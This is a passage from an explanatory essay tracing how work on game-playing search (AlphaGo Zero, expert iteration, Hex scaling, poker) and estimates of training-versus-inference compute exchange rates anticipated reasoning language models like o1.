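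Training then teaches the network to make the correction without the search. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, and each position gives a training example with two targets, the shares of visits $\pi$ and the eventual result of the game $z$. The training adjusts the network's probabilities $p$, value $v$ and parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

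The first term moves the value towards the result, and the last keeps the parameters small. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. In the example, it is about 1.13 for the network's original guess and 0.33 for a network that copies the search exactly. A better network then guides the search to stronger moves, which gives the network a better target to copy.

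Anthony, Tian and Barber published the same loop five months earlier, under the name expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). DeepMind developed it independently. The slow search is the "expert" and the fast network is its "apprentice". Anthony and colleagues compared the network with System 1, psychologists' label for fast, intuitive thinking, and the search with System 2, slow, deliberate thinking.

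They tested the loop on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons and the first to connect their own two sides wins. They first trained a network on 400,000 moves chosen by a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move and used no network. The trained network then won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead. So a network can learn most of what a long search finds and produce it in one step.

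Next they put the network inside the search. The combination beat plain search in 97% of games, even though consulting the network halved the search's speed. Plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original version. On the Elo scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, 97% is a lead of about 600 points and 56% is a lead of about 40. If every doubling helped as much as the first, plain search would have needed about fourteen doublings to catch up. Search is therefore worth much more when a good network guides it, which matters for the comparison with language models.

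The full loop learned faster and more steadily than a policy gradient method. The finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with handwritten rules, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. Anthony and colleagues did not claim it would beat the newer MoHex 2.0.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play, and after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind then trained a larger network for forty days and rated it with and without search. The network alone reached 3,055 Elo, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, while the full program with five seconds per move reached 5,185. A gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning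 Algorithm* (2017) reported that the same method reached superhuman play in chess and shogi within 24 hours.

Like STaR, AlphaGo Zero learns from an improved version of its own output, but it uses search instead of known answers to make the improvement. It also searches when it plays a match. Someone who knew both lines of work in 2022 could have asked what the equivalent of that search would be for a language model.

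### Christiano's reading of AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. The next day Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posted *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a short essay that treats the program as a pattern for systems outside games.

Christiano starts with a weak policy, a model that makes quick decisions of moderate quality. Calling it many times and combining the results gives better decisions than a single call. He calls this step amplification, and in AlphaGo Zero it is the tree search. Developers then train the weak policy to make these better decisions directly, which strengthens the next round of amplification. Outside Go, he suggested, the policy might answer questions, and amplification would split a hard question into pieces and answer each one. Or the policy might update a "cognitive workspace", and repeated updates would let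 it "think longer" about an issue.

The second suggestion comes close to a chain of thought, since a language model that writes out its reasoning updates a text again and again with the same network. Christiano made it more than four years before chain-of-thought prompting and nearly seven years before o1. He hoped that such systems would be safer, but did not forecast that they would be much more capable. Training a system against a reward requires a reward that captures what people want. Christiano thought that if a system starts out roughly sharing its developers' aims, letting it think longer might make it smarter while keeping those aims intact. The closest he came to a prediction was that if powerful AI "by good fortune" looked like AlphaGo Zero, this might go much of the way to an aligned system. He did not estimate the size of any gain or say when it might come.

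Christiano's loop trains the model to reach its conclusion without the long deliberation, while o1's RL on chain of thought trains the model to deliberate better, often at greater length.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that the search can be trusted in Go because somebody eventually wins the game, which keeps the network's guesses from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general. The commenter added that someone wins a simulated game even if both players move at random, and that the model in Christiano's scheme has no such signal. In a reply published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, a critic wrote that people understand how Monte Carlo tree search works, but that a system composed of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned as a whole.

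### Jones's exchange rate

AlphaGo Zero showed that search helps, but not how much training search could replace. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this on Hex, which he chose because the board can be any size and the rules are simple enough to run very fast. Using his own version of AlphaZero, he trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other, 1,024 games per pair. To fix the Elo scale, he had the best snapshots play a version of MoHex that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and he set perfect play to zero.

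Between random and perfect play, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo on every board size. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

These results were the main purpose of the paper. The trade-off between training and test-time compute came from a suggestion by Jared Kaplan, a physicist known for his work on how language models improve with size. Jones took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the size of their search from 1 node to 512, where a node is a position in the search tree. For a fixed playing strength, ten times more training compute removed the need for about fifteen times the test-time compute. If training compute grows by a factor $k$, then, test-time compute can shrink by a factor of

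$$15^{\log_{10} k} \approx k^{1.18}$$

Suppose a program needs a 512-node search to reach a certain rating. If the cost of each node stays the same, the rule gives:

| Training compute | Search needed for the same rating |
|---|---|
| as before | 512 nodes |
| 10 times more | about 34 nodes |
| 100 times more | about 2 nodes |
| 200 times more | 1 node, no lookahead |

The table, read from the bottom up, shows how much training search can replace. Going from no lookahead to the largest search Jones tried had about the same effect as 200 times more training. Matching a thousandfold increase in training would take 3,375 times more search, which is outside the range of his data. His curves also flatten at both ends, and search cannot improve on perfect play.

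Search must increase about fifteenfold to replace a tenfold increase in training, but which one uses less computation overall depends on how often people use the program. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which refits Jones's measurements, reports that one of his networks uses about 4.1 million arithmetic operations per node, so a 512-node search takes about 2.1 billion per move. Suppose that training the program took $10^{15}$ operations. Ten times more training would add $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations and save about 2 billion per move, so it would reduce the total only after some 4.6 million moves. More training therefore suits a company that answers billions of easy questions, while someone with a single hard position to solve should search.

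Jones had expected test-time compute to be much less effective than training compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other at a nearly equal rate. He reasoned that search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them.

His paper does not apply the trade-off to language models or predict anything about them, but it gave others a figure to use in their arguments. Epoch AI, a research institute, later estimated the trade-off for language models. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports the same smooth growth with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but these are small games with perfect information, unlike poker.

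### Poker, and Brown's statements from 2022 to 2024

In poker, each player holds cards that the other cannot see. A program that bets only with good hands soon gets no calls, so it has to decide how often to bet with each possible hand, including the bad ones. Brown's early programs worked this out beforehand by playing against copies of themselves for months, then followed the stored strategy during games without further calculation.

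In 2015 one of these programs lost to professional players by a sizeable margin. In *Noam Brown*, a December 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brown recalled that the humans sometimes thought for as long as five minutes over a difficult decision, while his program never tried to improve on its stored strategy. So he experimented with search. The new program computed a better strategy for the hand in progress by considering all 1,326 two-card combinations that either player could hold and playing out the rest of the hand. Its successor, Libratus, followed the stored strategy for the first half of each hand and searched to the end for the second half. In the 2017 match, it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands.

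Brown said in the interview that the work on enlarging the stored strategy was "dwarfed by the benefit that we got from search". In a TED talk in October 2024, a month after o1, he said that twenty seconds of thinking per hand improved the program as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the hosts' notes on a later interview with him, equates test-time compute with making the model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. Because the figures differ by up to a factor of a hundred, they are best read only as "several orders of magnitude".

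The AlphaGo Zero ratings give a rough check on Brown's estimate. Search added 2,130 Elo points. If Go followed the Hex rule of 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training, matching that gain without search would take about 18,000 times more training. This is roughly comparable to Brown's figure, though nobody has shown that the Hex rule holds for a program the size of AlphaGo Zero.

In the Fridman interview, Brown said that RL breakthroughs had rarely reached the real world outside games because it has no well-defined set of actions or reward function. He mentioned proving mathematical theorems as an exception. That was a good guess about where the method would work first, since o1's most striking result was on a mathematics exam.

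Two months later, in Imbue's episode *Noam Brown, FAIR* of 9 February 2023, he applied the lesson to language models. He observed that researchers were scaling up training while "the inference cost is still fixed", meaning that a model used the same amount of computation on each token however hard the question was. He thought that a way to use more computation when answering would bring "huge, huge gains". He added that the methods in poker and Go had all been specific to the game, and that somebody would need to find a general one.

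This is the most valuable prediction among the arguments from games, because Brown publicly and correctly identified the missing ingredient nineteen months before o1. He worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, at the time, so he was not passing on OpenAI's plans. He said the gains would be huge if someone found the method, but he didn't say how likely that was, how long it would take, or that the method would be RL on chain of thought.

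On 6 July 2023 Brown announced on Twitter that he had joined OpenAI to work on making the methods from games general. If that succeeded, he wrote, there might one day be language models "1,000x better than GPT-4". This is the only number in his statements about language models before o1, and it is unclear what it measures. Brown presumably meant something like the poker comparison, in which thinking for longer equals a much larger model, and which somebody could at least try to estimate. The number can't refer to AIME problems solved, because GPT-4o already solved about a tenth of them. Almost no outcome could disprove the prediction, because Brown qualified it with "if" and "one day".

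Brown's statements after he joined OpenAI can't be read as predictions in the same way as his claim at Meta that inference compute was neglected, because he was now working on the problem and may have known the first results. He has since described the debates inside OpenAI about how far to pursue the idea.

Brown's last public talk on the subject that can be dated before o1 was at the University of Washington on 23 May 2024. In the abstract for *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, Brown (2024) promised to highlight the role of search and planning in poker, Go and Diplomacy, a negotiation game, and then "point to potential future applications" to machine learning more broadly. The university announced that it would neither stream nor record the talk, but a video appeared on YouTube, apparently on 17 September 2024, five days after OpenAI announced o1. Until then only the audience had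 heard the full argument. The public abstract contains nothing that Brown had not already said more plainly on the Imbue podcast, so the lecture adds little to his record of prediction, though it explains the idea clearly in hindsight.

### McLaughlin on Leela and Stockfish

In June 2024, three months before o1, Aidan McLaughlin published an essay that made the argument from chess. He had worked on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program in the style of AlphaZero. In 2018 he and others on the team noticed that larger networks consistently played better than smaller ones. In 2019 Leela won the world championship for chess programs, beating Stockfish, whose programmers had written their chess knowledge into the code by hand. The Leela team then trained bigger networks on donated computers and finished its largest one just before the next championship, but Leela lost to Stockfish. McLaughlin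 attributed the loss to Stockfish's better search.

From this he concluded that giving language models search, which he defined as the ability to think for longer, "might upend Scaling Laws". Developers could get a much more capable system without waiting for enormous computing centres, because they could use a lot of compute on one important question at a time. He granted that training a bigger model might be the more efficient use of compute in general, but argued that search reaches high ability sooner in a narrow domain. He assumed that ten times more training compute was worth fifteen times more search compute, the same rate as in Jones's Hex results.

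The chess example supports this less strongly than he suggests, because better search was not the only difference between the Stockfish that lost in 2019 and the one that won. Stockfish also added a small neural network in 2020, which greatly improved its evaluation of positions. A fairer summary is that a small, fast network with a very deep search beat a large, slow network with a shallower one. That still favours using compute during play.

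After o1's release, McLaughlin wrote that the new models proved his prediction that developers can get models to think for longer instead of building bigger ones. He was right on that narrow point, and he had made the prediction publicly before the release. No one could work out from his Stockfish argument how a language model would learn to use the extra time. The page with his June essay now includes a screenshot from November 2024, so its current wording is not reliable evidence of exactly what he wrote in June.

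In the same later essay he complained that o1 did badly on the problems that matter most. He raised the main objection to the analogy, arguing that RL works when feedback is clear, as in board games and protein folding. He couldn't see how to reward a philosophy essay better than any human could write, because the teacher's grading would limit how good the essays could get.

### What games have and language lacks

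Every game of Go produces a winner, so even random self-play gives a program a little information about which moves were better. AlphaGo Zero could therefore start from scratch. A language model cannot, so DeepSeek had to begin with one that already solved some of the problems. In language, this kind of training has so far amplified ability that came from human text, which makes the timing of reasoning models harder to predict from games alone. Latent Space's notes record the view that reasoning models could have come only after GPT-4.

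A program also needs an estimate, in the middle of a game, of how likely it is to win. AlphaGo Zero learned to make this estimate from 29 million games of self-play in its longer training run, each with a definite result, and its search uses the estimate at every step. Nobody had a comparable estimate for half-finished reasoning, which is one reason DeepSeek's attempt at tree search failed.

Text also gives a search far more options than a board game does. A 9×9 Hex board has at most 81 legal moves, so there are at most about 3.5 billion sequences of five moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ continuations of five tokens, though most are nonsense and many of the rest are equivalent to one another. The rules of Hex also determine exactly which position follows each move. No such rules determine whether a sentence in an argument follows from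 the one before, except in formal mathematics, where a program can check each step.

In mathematics and programming, checking an answer against a known one or running the code can take the place of winning or losing a game. The comparison with games has held up well there but less well elsewhere, since o1 gained little in general knowledge and on some language tasks. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games that also pairs learning with System 1 and planning with System 2, limits the success of game-playing programs to "the narrow domain of combinatorial board games". A forecaster who accepted that limit but noticed that answers in school mathematics can also be clearly judged could have predicted both o1's large gain and its uneven spread. Of these statements, Brown's aside about theorem proving came closest to that prediction.

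### Expecting a search tree

People who reasoned from Go often expected language models to use tree search as well. The best-known attempt was *Tree of Thoughts*, which Yao, Yu and colleagues published in May 2023. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the player can take 9 from 13 to leave 4, 4 and 10, then take 4 from 10 to leave 4 and 6, and multiply those. At each step, GPT-4 proposed several next moves and judged whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24. A separate program kept the five most promising states and continued from those.

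GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with tree search. The model had no extra training for this, so the whole gain came from organising its guesses. The jump is about as large as the one from GPT-4o to o1 on the AIME. But the puzzle is almost a board game, with three moves and only a handful of numbers in each state. Hopeless states are often easy to spot, so the model can act as its own value function. The result showed that search could help a language model a great deal on problems structured like games, but not whether it would help on other problems.

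o1 appears to use a simpler method than a separate search program, at least when it answers a question, although many readers, including Interconnects, assumed at its release that OpenAI had used some form of search. Sequoia Capital's introduction to an interview with Brown and two colleagues describes o1 as using chains of thought and backtracking. A model that backtracks writes out one approach, recognizes that it fails, and returns to an earlier point to try another, all in a single text. This lets it explore alternatives much as a tree search does, but no separate program keeps track of branches, so the model has to learn when to give up on a line of reasoning. R1 shows that RL on final answers is enough to teach this.

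Search trees were not essential even in games. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) proposed a form of expert iteration "without Search Trees", with Hex as a point of reference. Christiano's essay had already described a policy that repeatedly updates a workspace, and Brown asked on the Imbue podcast for "a truly general way" to use extra computation, without saying what it should look like. Forecasts that left the mechanism open proved more accurate than those that copied it from AlphaGo, although they were also easier to get right. Those who predicted a tree may still be partly right about o1's training, since OpenAI has kept the details private.

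## Estimates of how much longer thinking is worth

Jones's Hex programs needed fifteen times more search to make up for ten times less training. From 2023, several researchers tried to estimate the equivalent rate for language models, mostly by reanalysing other people's published experiments. They measured compute in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, which puts Jones's rate at about 1.2 OOM of test-time compute for 1 OOM of training compute.

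### Epoch's exchange rates

In July 2023, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), written for the research institute Epoch AI, compared five techniques for making this trade-off. Running a model once takes far less compute than training it. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train and takes about $3 \times 10^{11}$ to generate a token, so training it took as much compute as generating about a trillion tokens.

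As with Jones's Hex programs, heavy use favours putting more compute into training and less into each answer. If 300 million people ask one question a day and each question takes 1,000 tokens, a year's answers cost about ten times as much as training a model of GPT-3's size. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected companies to keep popular products cheap to run, and wrote that "there will be substantially more capable versions" that use more compute per answer and stay out of general use. They did not say that companies already had such versions, but they thought companies might use them internally, for example to speed up their own AI research.

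The table gives the widest range, in orders of magnitude (OOM), over which each technique could trade one kind of compute for the other. The last column shows which kind the models of 2023 were saving.

| Technique | Training compute | Test-time compute | Models of 2023 used little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | training compute |
| Tree search (measured on Hex) | 1.6 | 1.6 | mixed |
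| Pruning (deleting the least important parameters) | about 1 | about 1 | training compute |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | test-time compute |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | test-time compute |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate | test-time compute |

The two rows on many attempts rest on AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes thousands of programs for a problem and submits a few of them. If it can submit only ten, extra attempts eventually stop helping because the filter that chooses among the programs can't reliably pick out the good ones. In that case, about 28 times more test-time compute replaces ten times more training. If tests can check every program, extra attempts keep helping, and a millionfold increase in test-time compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in this second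 figure because they had extrapolated to twice the range of their data, and because the gains had stopped on an easier set of mathematics problems.

Their rule of thumb was that 1 to 2 OOM more test-time compute replaces about 1 OOM of training compute on most language tasks, except those that need specific facts or very particular skills. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning, they thought developers could combine techniques to replace about 2 OOM of training compute with 2 to 3 OOM more test-time compute. They expected little gain from combining more than two techniques, since those that work in the same way interfere with each other. GPT-4 used roughly 2 OOM more training compute than GPT-3, so they concluded that, with more test-time compute, GPT-4 could already perform like a model larger than any that existed on some tasks. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation published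 after o1, still used their estimate of 1 to 2 OOM.

The empty row, for chain of thought, mattered most for o1. Villalobos and Atkinson had found little data on how chain of thought improves with more compute. They also saw it as a technique that a developer either uses or doesn't, which leaves no curve to fit. That was a fair view of prompting, which offers no good way to get ten times more useful reasoning from a model. Their closest evidence was Tree of Thoughts, whose accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of search steps. OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy against test-time compute later had the same shape.

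### Compute-equivalent gain

Five months later, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimated how much chain of thought was worth. Tom Davidson, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote it with three co-authors, including Villalobos. They wanted to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks, but ten points may be harder to gain on a mathematics test than on a quiz. So they converted each improvement into the extra training compute that would produce the same gain.

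Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ scores $p$ without a technique and $p^*$ with it. Let $C'$ be the training compute that a model would need to score $p^*$ without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the score as much as five times more training would have. Davidson's team ran no experiments, so they often had only a lower bound. If a small model with the technique beats a large one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute. Four of their entries concern reasoning:

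| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 9 | 10 times |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | more than 26 | 200 times |
| Training the verifier on steps instead of answers | about 8 | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions | more than 22 | unchanged |

The first two rows can be compared with Epoch's rule. The verifier uses 2.3 OOM at test time to replace at least 1.4 OOM of training, or about 1.6 for 1, which is within Epoch's range. Chain of thought does better, at about 1 for 1, but that figure is shaky because it comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had been trained on too little data for its size. This lowered the largest model's score without chain of thought and so made the smaller model's gain look bigger. When Davidson's team repeated the estimate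 on newer models, they got gains of between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. The eighth gave 0.05, which they called meaningless because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one. Most of these tests involved little mathematics, so both estimates may be right for their own kind of task.

The third row shows how to convert a score gain into an equivalent amount of pre-training when no larger model gives a direct comparison. Training on steps raised the score by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times more pre-training scored 20 points higher on the same problems. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, 8 points are equivalent to $200^{8/20} \approx 8$ times more pre-training.

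The method in the fourth row is the closest to STaR. The model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions, and the model trained on the ones that worked. This used 0.04% of the original training compute. The baseline model had no fine-tuning for code, and Davidson's team noted that a stronger baseline would shrink the gain. They also mentioned an experiment in which a model trained on its own chains of thought, but gave no figure for it.

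They also cautioned that researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique looks best, and that a high gain can mean that extra training hardly helps on that test, which makes any alternative look valuable. They added that multiplying the gains together would probably overstate the techniques' combined effect.

Davidson's team predicted that new techniques of this kind would keep improving models, and that larger models would often benefit more. They did not single out reasoning. They thought that majority voting and picking the best of several answers, two of the simplest ways to spend more compute at test time, might be one-off gains with little room for further improvement.

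### How to divide a fixed amount of compute

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024) uses Epoch's exchange rate to work out how a company should divide its compute between training models and answering users. It starts from a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model takes around 10 trillion tokens, each needing about three times as much compute, so training a model and answering users for a year took about the same amount of compute.

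Epoch's explanation assumes that ten times more training compute can replace ten times more test-time compute. Suppose a company uses 1 zettaFLOP ($10^{21}$ operations) for training and 100 for answering users. If it uses ten times more compute for training and a tenth as much per answer, each takes 10 zettaFLOP. The answers are just as good, and the total falls from 101 to 20. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal.

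The general rule allows for an uneven exchange. Suppose $\beta$ OOM of training replace $\alpha$ OOM of test-time compute. Starting from training compute $T$ and test-time compute $I$, a company can move along the line of equal quality by choosing a number $t$, and its total cost is then

$$10^{-\beta t}\,T + 10^{\alpha t}\,I$$

If the starting point is the cheapest, the slope of this expression must be zero at $t = 0$, which gives $\alpha I = \beta T$. The company should spend a share $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ on training and the rest on answers. If 1.5 OOM of test-time compute replaces 1 OOM of training compute, the middle of the 2023 range, that means 60% on training and 40% on answers. Moderate errors in this exchange rate change the split only a little. Spending on one would be ten times spending on the other only if the rate were about ten to one.

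By the same logic, a company that spends 100 times as much on training as on answers should train less and let the model think longer. Epoch stressed the opposite case, training more, because companies then had an incentive to make answers cheap. It said that the known ways of trading training for thinking might "run out of steam", but that unknown ones might extend the range. The second possibility came true, though Epoch said only that it was unclear how events would play out.

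### Snell and colleagues

The last estimate before o1, and the only one here based on new experiments with language models, came in August 2024 from Snell, Lee and colleagues in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They gave a model a fixed amount of extra compute for each question and tested how much its answers could improve. The best way to use the extra compute depended on how hard the question was. Allocating it question by question, with a method suited to each question's difficulty, was more than four times as efficient as the usual baseline, best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and a scoring rule picks the best.

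They then compared the smaller model with one 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute. With extra thinking, the smaller model did better on problems it could already sometimes solve without it.

That condition matters a lot, because extra thinking of this kind brings out ability that the model already has. To use invented numbers, if a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts is right is 97%. If it solves the problem on 0.1% of its attempts, the chance is under 2%, and even a perfect judge would rarely have a correct answer to pick.

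*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) extended the comparison after o1. With the right strategy, a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 competition mathematics problems. The best strategy again depended on the difficulty of the problem, as well as on the model and the reward model that judged its steps. The problems have clear answers, so we can conclude little from the result about writing or general knowledge.

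### What a tenfold rise in thinking was worth

Someone who had read Epoch's report in 2023 could have done the following sum. A model normally writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a developer finds a way to make it write 10,000 useful ones. At the same cost per token, that is ten times more test-time compute. If $r$ OOM of test-time compute replace 1 OOM of training, then $k$ times more thinking is worth

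$$k^{1/r}$$

times more training. With $k = 10$ and $r = 1.5$, the answer is about 4.6. The ends of Epoch's range, $r = 1$ and $r = 2$, give 10 and 3.2. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, later proposed counting each OOM of test-time compute as 0.7 OOM of training in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which gives 5.

Ten times more thinking was estimated to be worth roughly a third of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, measured in orders of magnitude. The full step would take about 1,000 times more thinking, or a million tokens of reasoning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used figures like these in his June 2024 essays.

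The calculation doesn't cover how to get the model to write 10,000 useful tokens, which is the hard part. Neither Epoch's two reports nor Davidson's team proposed RL for this. They estimated the gains from existing techniques, each of which stopped benefiting from more compute beyond a certain point. Villalobos and Atkinson said new techniques might appear, but they expected no tradeoff between training and inference compute to span more than three to four orders of magnitude as long as the new techniques resembled the old. This work supports the claim that longer thinking brings large gains and estimates their size, but it doesn't address how to train a model to think longer or when anyone would.

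### Checks against reasoning models

In October 2025, Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He split each improvement into what the RL-trained model gains when it writes no more than the old one did and what it gains from writing more. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, these gains were 6 and 28 percentage points, so longer thinking accounted for 82% of the improvement. It accounted for 63% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 92% on a mock version of the AIME.

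RL had made it useful to use chains of thought up to 30 times longer on the MATH problems. At the middle rate of 1.5, thirty times more thinking is worth about 9.7 times more training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cites a compute-equivalent gain of 10 for reasoning models on the same three benchmarks. The agreement is encouraging but a weak test, since Epoch's full range allows anything from 5.5 to 30, and part of the measured gain came from RL itself.

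Ruiloba Portilla's project, a fellowship with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, also tested the exchange rate directly. He grouped models by estimated training compute and asked how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 OOM, but his own numbers don't support that. The ratio is

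$$\frac{1{,}600{,}000}{111{,}300} \approx 14.4, \qquad \log_{10} 14.4 \approx 1.16$$

A difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25, or 2.8 million tokens. The corrected figure of 1.16 is still near the favourable end of Epoch's range and almost the same as Jones's rate for Hex.

Epoch counted compute, however, and larger models use more compute per token. By Epoch's rule of thumb, the compute needed to run a model once is about the square root of the compute used to train it, so a model trained with ten times the compute uses about 3.2 times as much per token. By that rule, the smaller models used only about 4.5 times as much compute, or 0.66 OOM more. Many recent models use only part of their network for each token, which narrows the difference in compute per token. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b differ ninefold in training compute but only 1.4-fold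 in the parameters active for each token. With that correction, the smaller models used about ten times as much compute, or 1 OOM more. On this one test, the 2023 estimate may therefore have undervalued thinking.

This measurement is rough because the training figures for most closed models are guesses, and each group averages the ten best runs, which may come from models of different ages. Age matters a lot. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to do the same.

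The rates also vary by task, as Villalobos and Atkinson had said they would. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared ordinary models with small ones that had learned to reason by imitating a larger model. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary model with seven billion parameters matched a reasoning model with three billion while using a fifth of the training compute. The reasoning models' answers to these questions were also 10 to 15 times longer. On open-ended tasks, reasoning came much closer to being worth the extra compute. Applying Epoch's average rate to every task would have overestimated the gains from reasoning on these tests.

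How long extra thinking keeps improving results is less settled than the rate. Forethought notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini on a set of visual puzzles without reaching a plateau. That is 4 OOM, the most Epoch had expected in 2023, although the comparison is between different models. Ord took this as a sign that a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations might perform like one trained with $10^{27}$. Ruiloba Portilla, by contrast, found that scores stopped rising at some number of tokens in every period he examined. That number generally grew over time, and models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens.

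None of the estimates from before o1 gave a rate for scaling up RL, the other half of OpenAI's announcement. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord tried to derive one from o1's two charts. He judged that both horizontal axes span a factor of 100. Across that range, thinking raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but RL raises it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, so Ord concluded that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match 100 times more thinking. He then assumed that 1,000 times more thinking equals 100 times more training, and credited this to Jones and Epoch. The figure is the middle of Epoch's range, but Jones's rate would equate 100 times more training with 225 times more thinking. Ord took the figure from the earlier estimates, so it can't be used to test them.

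Epoch AI replied that a few points on unlabelled axes are weak evidence, and that in one later study a better RL algorithm had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's GRPO. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to how people count the gains from longer thinking. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argued that a longer task naturally takes more compute, for a person as well as a model. It counted a gain as coming from longer thinking only if the model spends more relative to what a human would cost. That objection applies mainly to long tasks such as software projects. On exam questions like those on the AIME, the task stays the same and only the length of the reasoning changes, so the earlier exchange rates can still be read as intended.

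## Essays, forum posts and scenarios

Epoch and Davidson's team had left open how a developer could get a model to think longer. People writing on forums and personal websites were more willing to guess. Many of their statements were about prompting a finished model. Fewer people made the harder prediction that developers would train models to reason.

### What GPT-3's first users found

In July 2020, about eighteen months before Wei and colleagues published chain-of-thought prompting, hobbyists discovered that GPT-3 gives better answers when it writes out its reasoning. OpenAI had given a limited number of outsiders access to the model, and others used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model continues the player's story. The fullest account is *NN Inner Monologue*, a page by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who was among the first to write at length about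 GPT-3.

GPT-3 got most simple multiplication problems wrong when users asked for the answer outright. Players found that they could set up a conversation with a fictional character and coax the character into solving the problem step by step. Gwern's bibliography, the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, lists screenshots from 4chan, an anonymous message board. One shows users talking to the Wise Wolf Holo, a character from Japanese fantasy novels, and another does arithmetic inside a scene from a visual novel. The fiction helped because a language model continues a text plausibly, and when someone in a story asks a wise character to explain a sum, the plausible continuation is an explanation.

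Other users did without the story. On 17 July a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid reported that teaching GPT-3 to test candidate answers one after another, like a loop in a program, "also seems to work". A commenter on the forum Hacker News, blixt, found it helpful to have GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses before each answer. In one published transcript with such a monologue, someone asks who was president of the United States in 1600. GPT-3 writes in the monologue that the country did not exist then, and answers that the question makes no sense. The answer did not always follow from the monologue, though. When asked about life expectancy in the United States, the model wrote that the global figure is 72.3 years and that the American one should be close to it, and then answered 78.

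These users concluded that GPT-3 could do more than its first answers suggested if it was made to show its work. None of them measured the effect the way Wei and colleagues later did. One reader of the transcript asked whether the improvement would appear on a standard test such as CommonsenseQA, which Zelikman and colleagues used for STaR two years later. Another asked whether the behaviour was repeatable across runs.

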